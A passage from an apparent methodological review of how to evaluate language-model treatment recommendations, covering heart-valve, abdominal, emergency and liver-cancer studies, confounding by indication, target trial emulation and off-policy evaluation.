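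A study can deliberately oversample hard cases if it corrects for this afterwards. In a separate test of predicting death, Bao and colleagues chose 72 patients so that the agent's wrong predictions made up 46% of the set, compared with 26% in the full groups. They then weighted the results to match the original mix. The same method would work for treatment decisions on which doctors disagreed.

The last step is to keep the cases out of model training. Removing names protects patients, but developers can still train on the text. MIMIC-IV's terms barred Hager and colleagues from sending the data to outside companies such as OpenAI or Google, so they could test only models they could download. Evaluators who need a commercial model have to arrange a private connection and a contract that forbids the company from keeping the data. If a hospital trains its own model, it should also keep each patient's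 visits together, in either the training data or the test data.

If a model saw test cases during training, it should do better on cases from before its training cutoff than on later ones. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* compares the two groups and finds no significant difference. Gemini 3 Pro at its low setting scored 75 on the older cases and 83 on the newer ones, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. However, with only about 30 cases in each group, the comparison could easily miss a moderate advantage. Using new patients is safer. Cahoon and colleagues rebuilt their entire test from admissions two years later and found it about as hard as before.

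### What summaries hide: 80 patients with a narrowed heart valve

Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Surgeons can replace the valve in an open operation, or doctors can insert a new one through a catheter, a thin tube threaded through a blood vessel. The choice depends mainly on age, surgical risk, other illnesses and anatomy.

Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, took 80 patients whom a heart team in Berlin had discussed in 2022. The team, a panel of heart specialists, had chosen surgery for 24 and a catheter valve for 56. Nine models had to make the same choice: four from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5), Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral and BioGPT. Each answered ten times per patient under four conditions:

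- The original reports: two discharge letters and the reports on the coronary angiogram, heart ultrasound and CT scan.
- The same reports with a summary of the European guideline.
- A short case summary that the study team had written by hand.
- The case summary with the guideline text.

The researchers measured agreement with the heart team by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

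kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each side chooses each option. A model that recommends the catheter valve to everyone agrees with the heart team on 56 of 80 patients, or 70%. Its chance agreement is also 70%, so its kappa is 0. Suppose another model recommends the catheter valve to 60 patients and surgery to 20, matching the team on 46 and 10 of them respectively. It also agrees with the team on 70% of patients, but its chance agreement is 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60, so its kappa is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. Both models have the same accuracy, but only the second has shown any ability to distinguish between patients. A negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce.

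With the original reports, kappa ranged from -0.47 to 0.22, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring highest. Adding the guideline raised DeepSeek-R1's kappa to 0.40 but hardly changed the other models' scores. With both the hand-made summaries and the guideline, kappa ranged from -0.02 to 0.63, and the GPT-4 models and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as a simple program that followed the guideline's flowchart.

Given the original reports, most models recommended the catheter valve more often than the heart team did. Roeschl and colleagues divided each model's number of catheter recommendations by the heart team's. This ratio ranged from 0.95 to 1.51 with the original reports and from 0.46 to 1.23 with summaries and guideline text, where at least one model strongly favored surgery. (Recommending the catheter to all 80 patients would give only 1.43, so the calculation presumably leaves out undecided answers.)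 Given the original reports on a 56-year-old man with very low surgical risk, PaLM 2 recommended the catheter, citing high risk. The researchers suggest that the training data may have contained more about catheter valves than about surgery.

The summaries helped in at least two ways, by being short and by containing only facts that mattered. The study team took the list of those facts from the heart team's meeting form, so the heart team, whose decision served as the answer key, had also determined what the model would read. The study can't separate the effect of shorter text from the effect of this expert selection. Summaries written by someone who had never seen the form would help separate the two.

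Even so, success on prepared cases is weak evidence of success on records. To prepare the cases, someone had to read the letters and reports, find the risk score, notice a relevant illness and discard everything else. Roeschl and colleagues say this extraction is usually the most laborious part of the work. Once it was done, a flowchart matched the best models. The original reports can also contain useful details that a form omits. GPT-4 found a bulging aorta in one woman's CT report and correctly chose surgery.

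The study has limits besides its size. It included only patients at one heart centre whose records were sufficiently digitised. It left out treatment with drugs alone because the centre's patients arrive already selected for a new valve. The reports were in German. The models are now old, and the researchers didn't ask them to reason step by step.

Newer models read records better, but they still miss facts. Cahoon and colleagues had a language model generate questions about 68 Stanford patients, who had a median of 400 notes each, and kept 508 questions after physicians reviewed them. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 4.7, found 78% of the facts in the reference answers. The models rarely invented facts. In a sample of answers from across the models, 99.2% of the stated facts matched the record. Scoring against a single reference answer somewhat understates what models can do, since clinicians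 differ over which facts belong in it. But a treatment recommendation can go wrong because of one missing fact, such as that the patient takes a blood thinner.

### The abdominal cases, then and now

Hager and colleagues initially gave their models only the history of the illness. A model could then request a physical examination, particular blood tests or a scan, and it received the real result if one existed. Once it stopped requesting information, it gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The patients had appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder (cholecystitis), inflamed pouches in the colon (diverticulitis) or an inflamed pancreas (pancreatitis).

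On 80 patients with all the information supplied, four hospital doctors averaged about 89% accuracy, and the models, all based on Llama 2 from 2023, scored 16 to 25 points lower. Across all 2,400 cases, three of the models were 59% to 68% accurate with everything supplied and 46% to 55% accurate when they had to request information. One of the three requested a physical examination in only 64% of cases. Changing the order of the information changed one model's accuracy on pancreatitis by 18 points.

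The models' treatment recommendations were worse for the patients who most needed treatment. The models nearly always recommended removing an inflamed appendix, but only 6% to 26% of their plans for appendicitis included antibiotics. They rarely recommended surgery for a perforated colon. The researchers concluded that such models were not ready to make clinical decisions on their own, and that was a fair conclusion at the time.

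In November 2026, Bao and colleagues came close to repeating the 2024 tests. They used the same database, and the systems again had to request information. They tested three language models inside MIRA-v2, a successor to MIRA that can run on a hospital's own computers. The table compares the best of these three models with the best of the three from 2024 that had to request information.

| Disease | OASST, tested by Hager and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5, tested by Bao and colleagues |
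|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 82.0% | 99.2% |
| Cholecystitis | 48.0% | 91.0% |
| Diverticulitis | 45.5% | 95.6% |
| Pancreatitis | 44.1% | 98.1% |

The two studies selected their patients differently, but that can hardly explain gains of more than 40 points on three diseases. Human doctors no longer have a clear lead. Four board-certified physicians correctly diagnosed 77.6% of 290 admissions sampled from the earlier MIRA tests, and Decision2Care scored 84.6% when weighted to the same mix of diseases. Other diseases remain difficult, with Claude Sonnet 5 right on 53% of the 21 pneumonia cases and 40% of the seven brain haemorrhages. A test limited to the four abdominal diseases would leave out these harder cases and now look almost solved.

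Bao and colleagues also scored treatment for the patients whom all four systems had diagnosed correctly. They measured the share of indicated treatments that each system ordered and how often its drug orders followed guidelines.

| System | Correct diagnosis | Indicated treatments ordered | Drug orders that followed guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 95.1% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5 | 89.9% | 81.5% | 58.7% |
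| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 97.0% | 88.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 83.5% | 65.6% |

The doctors' documented first-day drug orders followed the guidelines 81.4% of the time. GLM-5 ranked second in diagnosis but last in both treatment columns. The rank correlation between diagnosis and each treatment measure is 0. With only four systems, this could easily be chance. Treatment was also scored only for correctly diagnosed patients, which removes the most obvious way a wrong diagnosis leads to bad treatment. Still, the result is a reason not to use one column as a substitute for another.

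Decision2Care also has an advantage that has little to do with medical judgement, because its software goes through a separate yes-or-no question for each category of drug, like a checklist. Six of the seven treatments on which it significantly beat another system were supportive care, which is easy to forget without a prompt.

Decision2Care recommended removing the appendix in all 147 of its correctly diagnosed appendicitis cases and the gallbladder in 100 of 101 cholecystitis cases. The hospital's actual rates for these operations were 92.5% and 90.0%. Some of the patients who didn't have surgery may have been too ill for it or have refused it. A scoring system that requires the operation whenever the diagnosis is right can't show whether a model would identify such patients.

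### Emergency records in *Science*

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 30 April 2026) reports a much more favourable result with real records. The researchers gave OpenAI's o1 the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston at three points: on arrival, after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. The model and two experienced physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses from the same text, and two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them.

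| Lists with the right or a very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

On arrival, o1 was right for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, its lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients. The blinding worked well, with one grader answering "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. Their initial scores matched on only 54% of lists, so the grading depended a good deal on judgement.

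According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Harvard said that the team had not preprocessed the records. This seems to contradict the Berlin result, but the records were a different kind of text. The study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), lists a presumptive diagnosis in the arrival data, the emergency doctor's reasoning in the second set, and the admitting doctors' assessment and plan in the third. Clinicians had therefore already done much of the sorting that the Berlin team did by hand. The physicians compared with o1 had the same information, so the comparison is fair, but the same input would give away the answer in a test of treatment recommendations.

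The patients were a random sample from two weeks of admissions, which is much better than choosing tidy records. But all of them went to a general medical ward or intensive care, so the sample couldn't show whether a model would recognise someone who was safe to send home.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) quotes Adam Rodman, one of the study's authors, saying that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world". Rodman's claim is about diagnosis, but Brodeur and colleagues themselves note that emergency decisions often centre on how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro also distinguishes the second opinions in the study from managing patients.

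The paper tests management on five written vignettes with prepared facts. An earlier version of the model, o1-preview, had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. The difference is large, but it comes from five cases of the kind that the Berlin summaries made easier.

Diagnostic accuracy is a better predictor of treatment quality when the diagnosis largely determines the treatment. For most patients with appendicitis it nearly does, so a model that misses the diagnosis will probably give poor advice. In the valve study, all 80 patients had the same diagnosis, and the models were given it. Every model would have scored full marks on a diagnostic test of those patients, but their agreement with the heart team on treatment ranged from worse than chance to substantial.

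Researchers could adapt the *Science* design to test treatment recommendations by keeping the random draw and the three time points, adding patients who went home, and deleting the doctors' assessments and plans. The model and the physicians would then recommend next steps, and a blinded panel would grade the answers.

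## Comparing survival when treatment did and did not match the model's advice

Expert panels are expensive, while hospitals and cancer registries already hold dates of death. The simplest way to use those dates is to run a model on old cases and compare the survival of patients whose treatment agreed with the model's recommendation (the matched patients) with that of the rest (the unmatched patients). Longer survival among the matched patients does not necessarily mean that the model gives good advice.

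The woman with the 7 cm tumour had treatment that matched Birch's advice but not Alder's, so her 30 months of survival would count in Birch's favour.

Researchers usually report this comparison as a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which patients who are still alive die at a given moment. If 3 of every 100 living matched patients die in a month, and 4 of every 100 living unmatched patients, the hazard ratio is about 0.75. A ratio below 1 means that the matched patients die more slowly, and a ratio above 1 means that they die faster. The standard method, Cox regression, assumes that the ratio stays the same throughout follow-up. In that case

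share of matched patients alive = (share of unmatched patients alive)^(hazard ratio).

If 60% of patients whose treatment did not match the model's advice are alive after three years, a hazard ratio of 0.743 implies that about 68% of those whose treatment did match are alive. It does not mean that they live 26% longer or that 26% fewer of them die.

### The Korean liver cancer registry

Yang and colleagues applied this design to 13,614 patients diagnosed with liver cancer at Korean hospitals between 2008 and 2020. In March 2025 they asked ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 to choose a treatment for each patient. The doctors had made their decisions years before these models existed, so the models can't have influenced those decisions.

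The models received a table of the cohort, a list explaining its columns and a PDF of treatment guidelines, but no notes. Their instructions were to act as the attending physician and fill in a new column with one treatment per patient. A chatbot that has to fill in thousands of rows may well write a few rules and apply them to the whole table, so this may test how well it turns a guideline into rules more than how well it advises on individual patients. The table also lacked imaging details that a surgeon needs to decide whether an operation is possible, such as where in the liver a tumour lay and how close it was to large blood vessels.

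ChatGPT's choice matched the actual treatment in 31.1% of cases, Gemini's in 32.7% and Claude's in 26.8%. The hazard ratios below compare matched with unmatched patients and are adjusted for other clinical variables.

| Model | Early disease (stage A) | Intermediate (stage B) | Advanced (stage C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.743 | 1.008 | 1.650 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.902 | 1.150 | 1.586 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.849 | 1.058 | 1.483 |

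All the ratios for early and advanced disease are statistically significant, as is Gemini's for intermediate disease. Taken at face value, they would mean that all three models give good advice on early cancers and harmful advice on advanced ones, with ChatGPT's advice the best of the three for early disease and the worst for advanced disease.

Yang and colleagues also fitted decision trees to see which variables best predicted each set of choices. Cancer stage was the best predictor for the doctors and for all three models. For the doctors, the next most important were platelet count and a measure of blood clotting, both of which tend to worsen as the liver fails. The models' choices depended more on tumour size and number, and on whether the tumours had grown into the portal vein.

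The paper's tables are a safer source for its figures than its text. The text gives the share of patients in stage A as 43.2%, but the table of patient characteristics gives 29.9%, and the table's three stages add up to the full cohort. The text also swaps the matched and unmatched groups when it reports how often the cancer had spread beyond the liver. In the table, it had spread in 15.3% of patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's advice and 8.6% of those whose treatment did not. The definition of a match is also unclear. Under the paper's stated methods, a different drug of the same kind did not count as a mismatch, but the list of common disagreements includes 87 patients who received sorafenib when ChatGPT had recommended lenvatinib, a similar drug.

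The low concordance may partly reflect the models' age and the limited data they received. *Performance of GPT-based large language models in hepatocellular carcinoma stratification* (June 2026) compared GPT versions with a hospital's tumour board on 106 patients, using clinical, laboratory and radiology reports. GPT-4 matched the board's answer in 45.3% or 51.9% of cases, depending on the prompt. The highest concordance was 84.0%, from o3, and GPT-5.4 reached 72.6%. But higher concordance would not make the survival comparison easier to interpret.

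### Confounding by indication

Doctors choose treatments partly according to how ill patients are. This creates confounding by indication, which can make a treatment look either harmful or helpful. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of insulin, which can seem to cause heart attacks because doctors often prescribe it late in diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high. The same bias can produce both Korean results even if the choice of treatment makes no difference to survival.

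In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients have advanced liver cancer. Half have good liver reserve, meaning that enough of the liver still works, and half have poor reserve. Whichever treatment they get, 30% of those with good reserve and 60% of those with poor reserve die within a year. A model recommends systemic drugs for all 1,000. The doctors prefer local treatment for patients whose livers can tolerate it, so they give the drugs to 100 of the patients with good reserve and 400 of those with poor reserve.

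| | Good reserve | Poor reserve | Deaths within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched (had the drugs) | 100 patients, 30 deaths | 400 patients, 240 deaths | 270 of 500 (54%) |
| Unmatched (had local treatment) | 400 patients, 120 deaths | 100 patients, 60 deaths | 180 of 500 (36%) |

Every patient had the same chance of surviving on either treatment. But patients whose treatment matched the model's advice died faster, with a hazard ratio of about 1.7 over the year, which makes the advice look dangerous.

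Now suppose the model recommends surgery for all 1,000 patients, and the doctors operate on 400 of those with good reserve and 100 of those with poor reserve. The two rows of the table change places, with deaths now at 36% among the matched patients and 54% among the unmatched ones. Following the model's advice appears to save lives, even though the model has no more medical insight than before.

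The Korean patients differed in this way. In early disease, where ChatGPT often recommended surgery, patients whose treatment matched its advice were on average three years younger than the unmatched patients and had better liver function. In advanced disease, the matched patients had worse liver function, with an average bilirubin of 3.47 mg/dL compared with 2.28 in the unmatched patients. The cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62.4% of the matched patients and 23.7% of the unmatched ones.

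Correct advice can even worsen a model's hazard ratio. If a patient is close to death, a good model and a good doctor will both recommend comfort care, so the patient counts as matched and soon dies. Comfort care was one of the treatments on which ChatGPT and the Korean doctors agreed most often.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that the associations probably reflect differences between patients rather than the models' own performance. They also conclude that the models lack "sufficient contextual awareness" for complex decisions, which may be correct, but the hazard ratios are not evidence for it.

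The problem is also older than AI. De Koning, Klazinga and colleagues (2005) encountered a variant of it in *The role of 'confounding by indication'*, when they studied whether patients had fewer strokes if their family doctors followed the prevention guidelines.

### What adjustment and weighting can repair

In the invented example, the error is easy to fix by comparing patients with the same liver reserve, if the data include it. Whether or not treatment matched the model's advice, 30% of patients with good reserve die, as do 60% of those with poor reserve. A regression makes this kind of comparison for many variables at once.

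Weighting reaches the same answer by another route. Each patient counts in inverse proportion to the probability that someone like them would end up in their group. One in five patients with good reserve was matched, so each of those counts five times. Four in five patients with poor reserve were matched, so each of them counts 1.25 times. Among the matched patients, the weighted death rate is

(30 × 5 + 240 × 1.25) / (100 × 5 + 400 × 1.25) = 450 / 1,000 = 45%.

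The same calculation gives 45% for the unmatched patients, and the false effect disappears.

The 18-point gap disappears only because the example measures liver reserve perfectly. If the data instead put one patient in five in the wrong category, regardless of treatment, weighting on that measure would give death rates of 51.6% and 38.4%, and the hazard ratio would still be about 1.5. The adjustment would remove only about a quarter of the gap.

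Researchers usually check whether weighting has worked by comparing the two groups' averages on each recorded variable. This would not reveal the problem here, because recorded reserve would be perfectly balanced. But 72% of the weighted matched group would actually have poor reserve, compared with 28% of the unmatched group. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, used simulated patients to study the same danger in intensive care, where weak adjustment for severity can make a treatment look useless or even harmful.

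Yang and colleagues adjusted the comparison in several ways. The last column of this table shows a doubly robust analysis, which combines a model of which patients received the advised treatment with a model of survival, and needs only one of the two to be right.

| ChatGPT 4o, matched against unmatched | Unadjusted | Regression | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early disease | 0.626 | 0.743 | 0.847 | 0.789 |
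| Advanced disease | 2.271 | 1.650 | 1.513 | 1.571 |

Every adjustment moved the ratios towards 1. The remaining difference could reflect a real difference between treatments, or factors that the registry measured badly or not at all. In the invented example, where treatment had no effect, imperfect adjustment lowered the ratio from about 1.7 to 1.5, so a remaining ratio of this size is not strong evidence of an effect. The consistency of the last three columns offers limited reassurance, because all three methods rely on the same recorded variables.

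Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, measured how well such adjustment works. They tried to reproduce the results of 141 randomised cancer trials using patients from a large US registry. They counted a registry result as agreeing if its hazard ratio fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval. Without adjustment, 56% agreed. Regression raised this to 70% and weighting to 64%.

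For 57 of the 92 trials that found no significant difference in survival, the registry analysis found a significant difference even after regression. The typical registry analysis had 6,543 patients, compared with 396 in the typical trial, but a bigger sample makes a biased estimate more precise without making it more accurate. The Korean data are better in one respect, because they include blood tests and a measure of how active each patient was, which the US registry lacked. Analyses of the Korean data would probably match trial results more often, but nobody has made that comparison.

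### What a match can mean

The design has another flaw that perfect adjustment would not fix. Following the model would have changed nothing for matched patients, because their doctors had already chosen the same treatment. Only unmatched patients could have gained or lost by following it, and their records show what happened when they received a different treatment. The comparison is therefore between two groups of patients who were treated as their doctors chose, and the model did not change anyone's care in either group.

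Even a perfectly adjusted ratio would only compare the recommended treatment with the mix of other treatments doctors used, which can vary between hospitals. The same advice would look better at a hospital where the unmatched patients received poor care than at one where they received an equally good alternative.

The intermediate-stage patients in Korea show that a match may reveal little about a model. ChatGPT's advice matched the treatment of 2,079 patients in this stage, and it had the same number of matches on standard chemoembolisation in the whole cohort. Unless this is a coincidence, the matched patients in this stage were those who had chemoembolisation. The adjusted ratio of 1.008 then compares that treatment with all the others, and a rule recommending chemoembolisation for every intermediate-stage patient would have produced nearly the same result.

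Yang and colleagues also compared patients who had the same treatment. Those for whom the model had recommended that treatment did not consistently live longer than the average for everyone who had it. In some groups, such as early-stage patients who had ablation, they lived about as long as the average or less. If the model were good at identifying which patients do well on each treatment, we would expect a more consistent survival advantage, though such an advantage could also arise because the model recommended treatments to healthier patients.

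Comparing the three models this way is no more informative. Yang and colleagues took the 6,078 patients whose treatment matched at least one model's advice, and randomly assigned those who matched several models to one of them. After weighting, survival did not differ significantly between the three groups. But many patients qualified for more than one group, and each group left out every patient whose treatment differed from the model's advice. Three models of very different quality could have produced the same result, so it doesn't provide a ranking to compare with the models' exam scores.

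### Watson for Oncology and later recommenders

Researchers used this design before chatbots existed. IBM's Watson for Oncology combined language processing with a knowledge base that drew on US guidelines and the practice of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. It sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". The 2026 review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* found 26 studies of the system. Concordance ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%, and was generally lower in advanced disease, in older patients and where the recommended treatments were hard to get.

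*Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports on 235 patients with stomach cancer at a hospital in Qingdao, China. The 54.5% whose treatment Watson had recommended or listed for consideration survived 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 months for the others. The abstract gives an adjusted hazard ratio of 0.312, but the paper's table lists that as the unadjusted ratio and 0.374 as the adjusted one.

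Either figure would be an extraordinary benefit. Of the 107 unmatched patients, 55 had received a drug combination called SOX, which is common in China but was missing from Watson's options. That omission explains about half of the mismatches. Tian and colleagues cite evidence that SOX is about as safe and effective as a similar combination. If so, inferior treatment of those 55 patients can hardly explain why the unmatched group died so much faster. Adding SOX to Watson's options would have raised concordance to 77.9% without changing anyone's care. The paper nevertheless concludes that the results "further confirmed the safety and effectiveness of incorporating AI".

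Mao, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer*, found a similar association in 175 patients in Wenzhou. The hazard ratio was 2.784 for unmatched against matched patients, or about 0.36 for matched against unmatched. Concordance fell from 87.5% in stage I to 47.1% in stage IV, so matched patients tended to have earlier-stage cancers. Mao and colleagues suggest that some patients with late-stage cancer gave up treatment or chose cheaper drugs because they could not afford what Watson recommended. Poverty may therefore explain part of the survival difference, since it can shorten lives in other ways too.

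The comparison can be circular when the system was trained on past outcomes. *Evaluating treatment strategies and machine learning based treatment recommendation system* describes a program for older patients with aggressive brain tumours that recommends the treatment with the highest predicted survival. After a year and a half, 34.9% of patients whose treatment matched the recommendation were alive, compared with 15.8% of unmatched patients. But if doctors had given the most intensive treatment to the fittest patients, the program could have learned to associate that treatment with long survival and recommended it widely. The matched patients would then include those who had received it, who were unusually fit to begin with. Testing the program on held-out patients from the same hospitals would not expose the mistake, because the same doctors' habits shaped both sets of data. In a separate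 external group, the difference was smaller (47.9% against 37.9%), and the confidence interval for the matched patients ran from 19.6% to 100%.

A wider gap in outcomes between matched and unmatched patients does not show that a model is better either. *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* compares two versions of a program that recommends how to support patients' breathing, one enhanced with a language model. Among patients for whom the enhanced version recommended high-flow oxygen through the nose, those who received something else had a 97% higher rate of needing a ventilator than the whole group. Doctors may have chosen something else because they saw those patients getting worse. A model that sorts patients by risk more accurately could widen this gap without improving anyone's treatment.

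### Bad rules that pass the same test

Studies of drug doses use a variant of this design, plotting patients' death rates against the difference between the dose given and the dose a program recommended. If death rates are lowest where the difference is zero, the curve looks like a U or a V, and the program seems to recommend the right dose. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) described such a curve as "indicating the validity of the learned policy" (a policy is a rule for choosing treatment).

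Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed that the inference fails. They used the records of 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and drew the curve for a program that had learned doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The curve had the expected U shape, but so did the curves for two plainly bad rules, one that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. For the blood pressure drugs, the three curves were indistinguishable.

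Confounding by indication explains the never-treat rule's curve. The rule's advice matches the care of patients who received no drug, and they were the least ill. The other curves look similar because of how the researchers grouped the doses. Most doses a rule could recommend were tiny compared with the largest doses given, so nearly every recommendation was close to zero on the chart.

*medDreamer* (2025) still treats a V-shaped curve as the sign of a good policy, alongside other measures. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) compares the curves for two sedation policies. Closer agreement with one policy went with lower mortality, while closer agreement with the other went with higher mortality. The apparently safer policy tended to recommend lower doses, especially of the sedative propofol. Lower doses may be safer, but patients who need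 less sedation may also be less ill.

Evaluators can borrow Gottesman and colleagues' check at almost no cost. Before interpreting a hazard ratio for a language model, they can calculate the same ratio for a crude rule, such as surgery for every early cancer and systemic drugs for every advanced one. If the crude rule does as well as the model, the ratio is no evidence of the model's judgement. (A purely random rule is less useful here than it was for doses. It matches every treatment equally often, so its hazard ratio should be close to 1 even when the data are badly confounded.)

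### Designing the comparison as a trial

Some errors come from the way researchers set up the comparison and would occur even if the record contained everything about the patients. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, describe a remedy called target trial emulation. Researchers first write down the randomised trial that would answer their question, and then make the analysis of the records follow it as closely as possible. For drugs against chemoembolisation in advanced liver cancer, the plan might look like this:

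| Part of the trial | Choice | Error it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Newly diagnosed, untreated, and suitable for both treatments on the day of the decision | Including patients who could never have had one of the treatments |
| Strategies | Start the drugs within six weeks, or start chemoembolisation within six weeks | Comparing one treatment with a mixture of all the others |
| Time zero | The day of the treatment meeting | Ignoring patients who die while waiting |
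| Follow-up | From time zero until death or a fixed date, for everyone | Counting survival from different points in the illness |

Time zero, the start of follow-up, causes the most trouble. Hansford and colleagues give the example of lung cancer patients who have surgery within six months of diagnosis. Anyone in the surgery group must have lived long enough to have the operation, while patients who die waiting are counted in the group without surgery. This gives the surgery group a period of "immortal time", during which its members could not have died, and makes surgery look better than it is.

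This can reverse a result. In one study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, a naive analysis gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, apparently a large benefit. When the analysis followed the design of a trial, the ratio was 1.12, compatible with the trial's result. In colon cancer, a naive analysis suggested that a shorter course of chemotherapy more than tripled the death rate (hazard ratio 3.33). The corrected ratio was 0.96, the same as in the trial, but with a wide confidence interval.

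The colon cancer researchers used a method called clone-censor-weight. On the day of the decision, the record doesn't show which treatment a patient will end up having, so the analyst enters a copy of the patient in each group. The analyst removes a copy when the patient's care departs from that group's strategy. If the liver patient has chemoembolisation in week three, her copy in the drug group is removed then. Had she died in week two, her death would have counted in both groups. Weighting then compensates for differences between the removed copies and those that remain.

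Yang and colleagues measured survival from the start of treatment. This leaves out the wait beforehand, during which a patient may become too ill for the planned operation and end up with comfort care. It is also unclear when "treatment" starts for someone who has none. They also excluded 2,640 patients with insufficient follow-up, which nobody could have known at the start. As a check, they repeated the analysis with only the patients who had survived a year, and the pattern persisted. This check addresses some of the immortal time, but it drops everyone who died in the first year, a large and important group in advanced liver cancer, and it does not address confounding.

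In a target trial, the evaluator can also run the model on what was known at time zero and treat its recommendation as a baseline characteristic of the patient. The analysis can then compare drugs with chemoembolisation separately among patients for whom the model recommends drugs and those for whom it recommends chemoembolisation. If the recommended treatment works better than the alternative in both groups, the model's recommendations identify which treatment suits which patients. Comparing survival only by whether treatment matched the model's advice can't show this. The method requires that the model recommend each treatment for a reasonable number of patients and that doctors sometimes gave the other treatment. Summarising the quality of all the model's recommendations in a single figure requires estimators from off-policy evaluation.

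Emulated trials agree fairly well with real ones, and better when they closely follow the real trial's design. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of an emulation and the trial it copied. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the emulation followed the trial most closely. Nearly all the pairs concerned drugs, so the figures may not apply to a choice between surgery, ablation and chemoembolisation, which depends more on how the surgeon reads a scan.

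No study design can make up for information that nobody recorded. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, points out that doctors also respond to frailty, patients' preferences and their own tolerance of risk, which most datasets leave out. Weighting can't balance these factors, and Vart prefers the term "approximation" to "emulation" so that readers don't mistake the method for a trial. Recorded data can also be unreliable. In one hospital's records, 54.5% of patients had implausible changes in smoking status, such as from current smoker to never having smoked.

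Evaluators with full hospital records have an advantage over those with a registry, because the notes may record that a patient looked frail or that a tumour was too close to a vessel to remove. They can add such facts to the adjustment and see whether the hazard ratio changes. They can also start with a question that a randomised trial has answered, such as how one drug compares with another, and check whether their data and method reproduce the trial's result. If they don't, the same data are unlikely to support a reliable judgement of a model's advice.

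## Estimating outcomes if the model's advice had been followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a group of patients would have fared if they had all received the treatments a model recommends. A policy is a rule for choosing treatments, and its value is the average outcome of patients treated under it. The value of the doctors' policy can be estimated directly from the records, which contain its results. Nobody followed the model's policy, so its value has to be estimated from patients whose doctors happened to choose what the model would have recommended.

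In the previous section's invented example of 1,000 patients with advanced liver cancer, the weighted death rate among patients who had the recommended drugs was 45%. This estimates the death rate if all 1,000 had been treated as the model advised. We now compare it with the actual death rate among all 1,000 patients, rather than only those whose treatment differed from the advice. That rate was also 45% (450 deaths), so following the advice would have made no difference, which is correct because the two treatments are equally good.

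### Turning text into probabilities

The calculation needs the probability that the model recommends each treatment on a fixed list. An evaluator can estimate these probabilities by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer. Suppose Alder, asked ten times about the woman with the 7 cm tumour, recommends systemic drugs eight times, chemoembolisation once and another scan once. The estimated probabilities are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Some advice won't match anything on the list. The evaluator should report how often this happens, because the records contain no outcomes for treatments that nobody gave.

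*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents a more exact method for choosing doses in sepsis. The model's answer is restricted to two digits from 0 to 4, one for the dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and one for the volume of intravenous fluid. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text before writing one, so the researchers could read the probabilities of the five permitted digits. Multiplying the probability of a vasopressor digit by that of the fluid digit following it gives the exact probability of each of the 25 combinations. This works only for models that provide access to these probabilities, which many commercial ones do not.

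### One decision

The evaluator also needs the probability that the doctors would choose each treatment for a given patient. Patient records don't contain these probabilities, so a statistical model has to estimate them from the treatments doctors chose for similar patients. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), the final result depends critically on the accuracy of these estimates.

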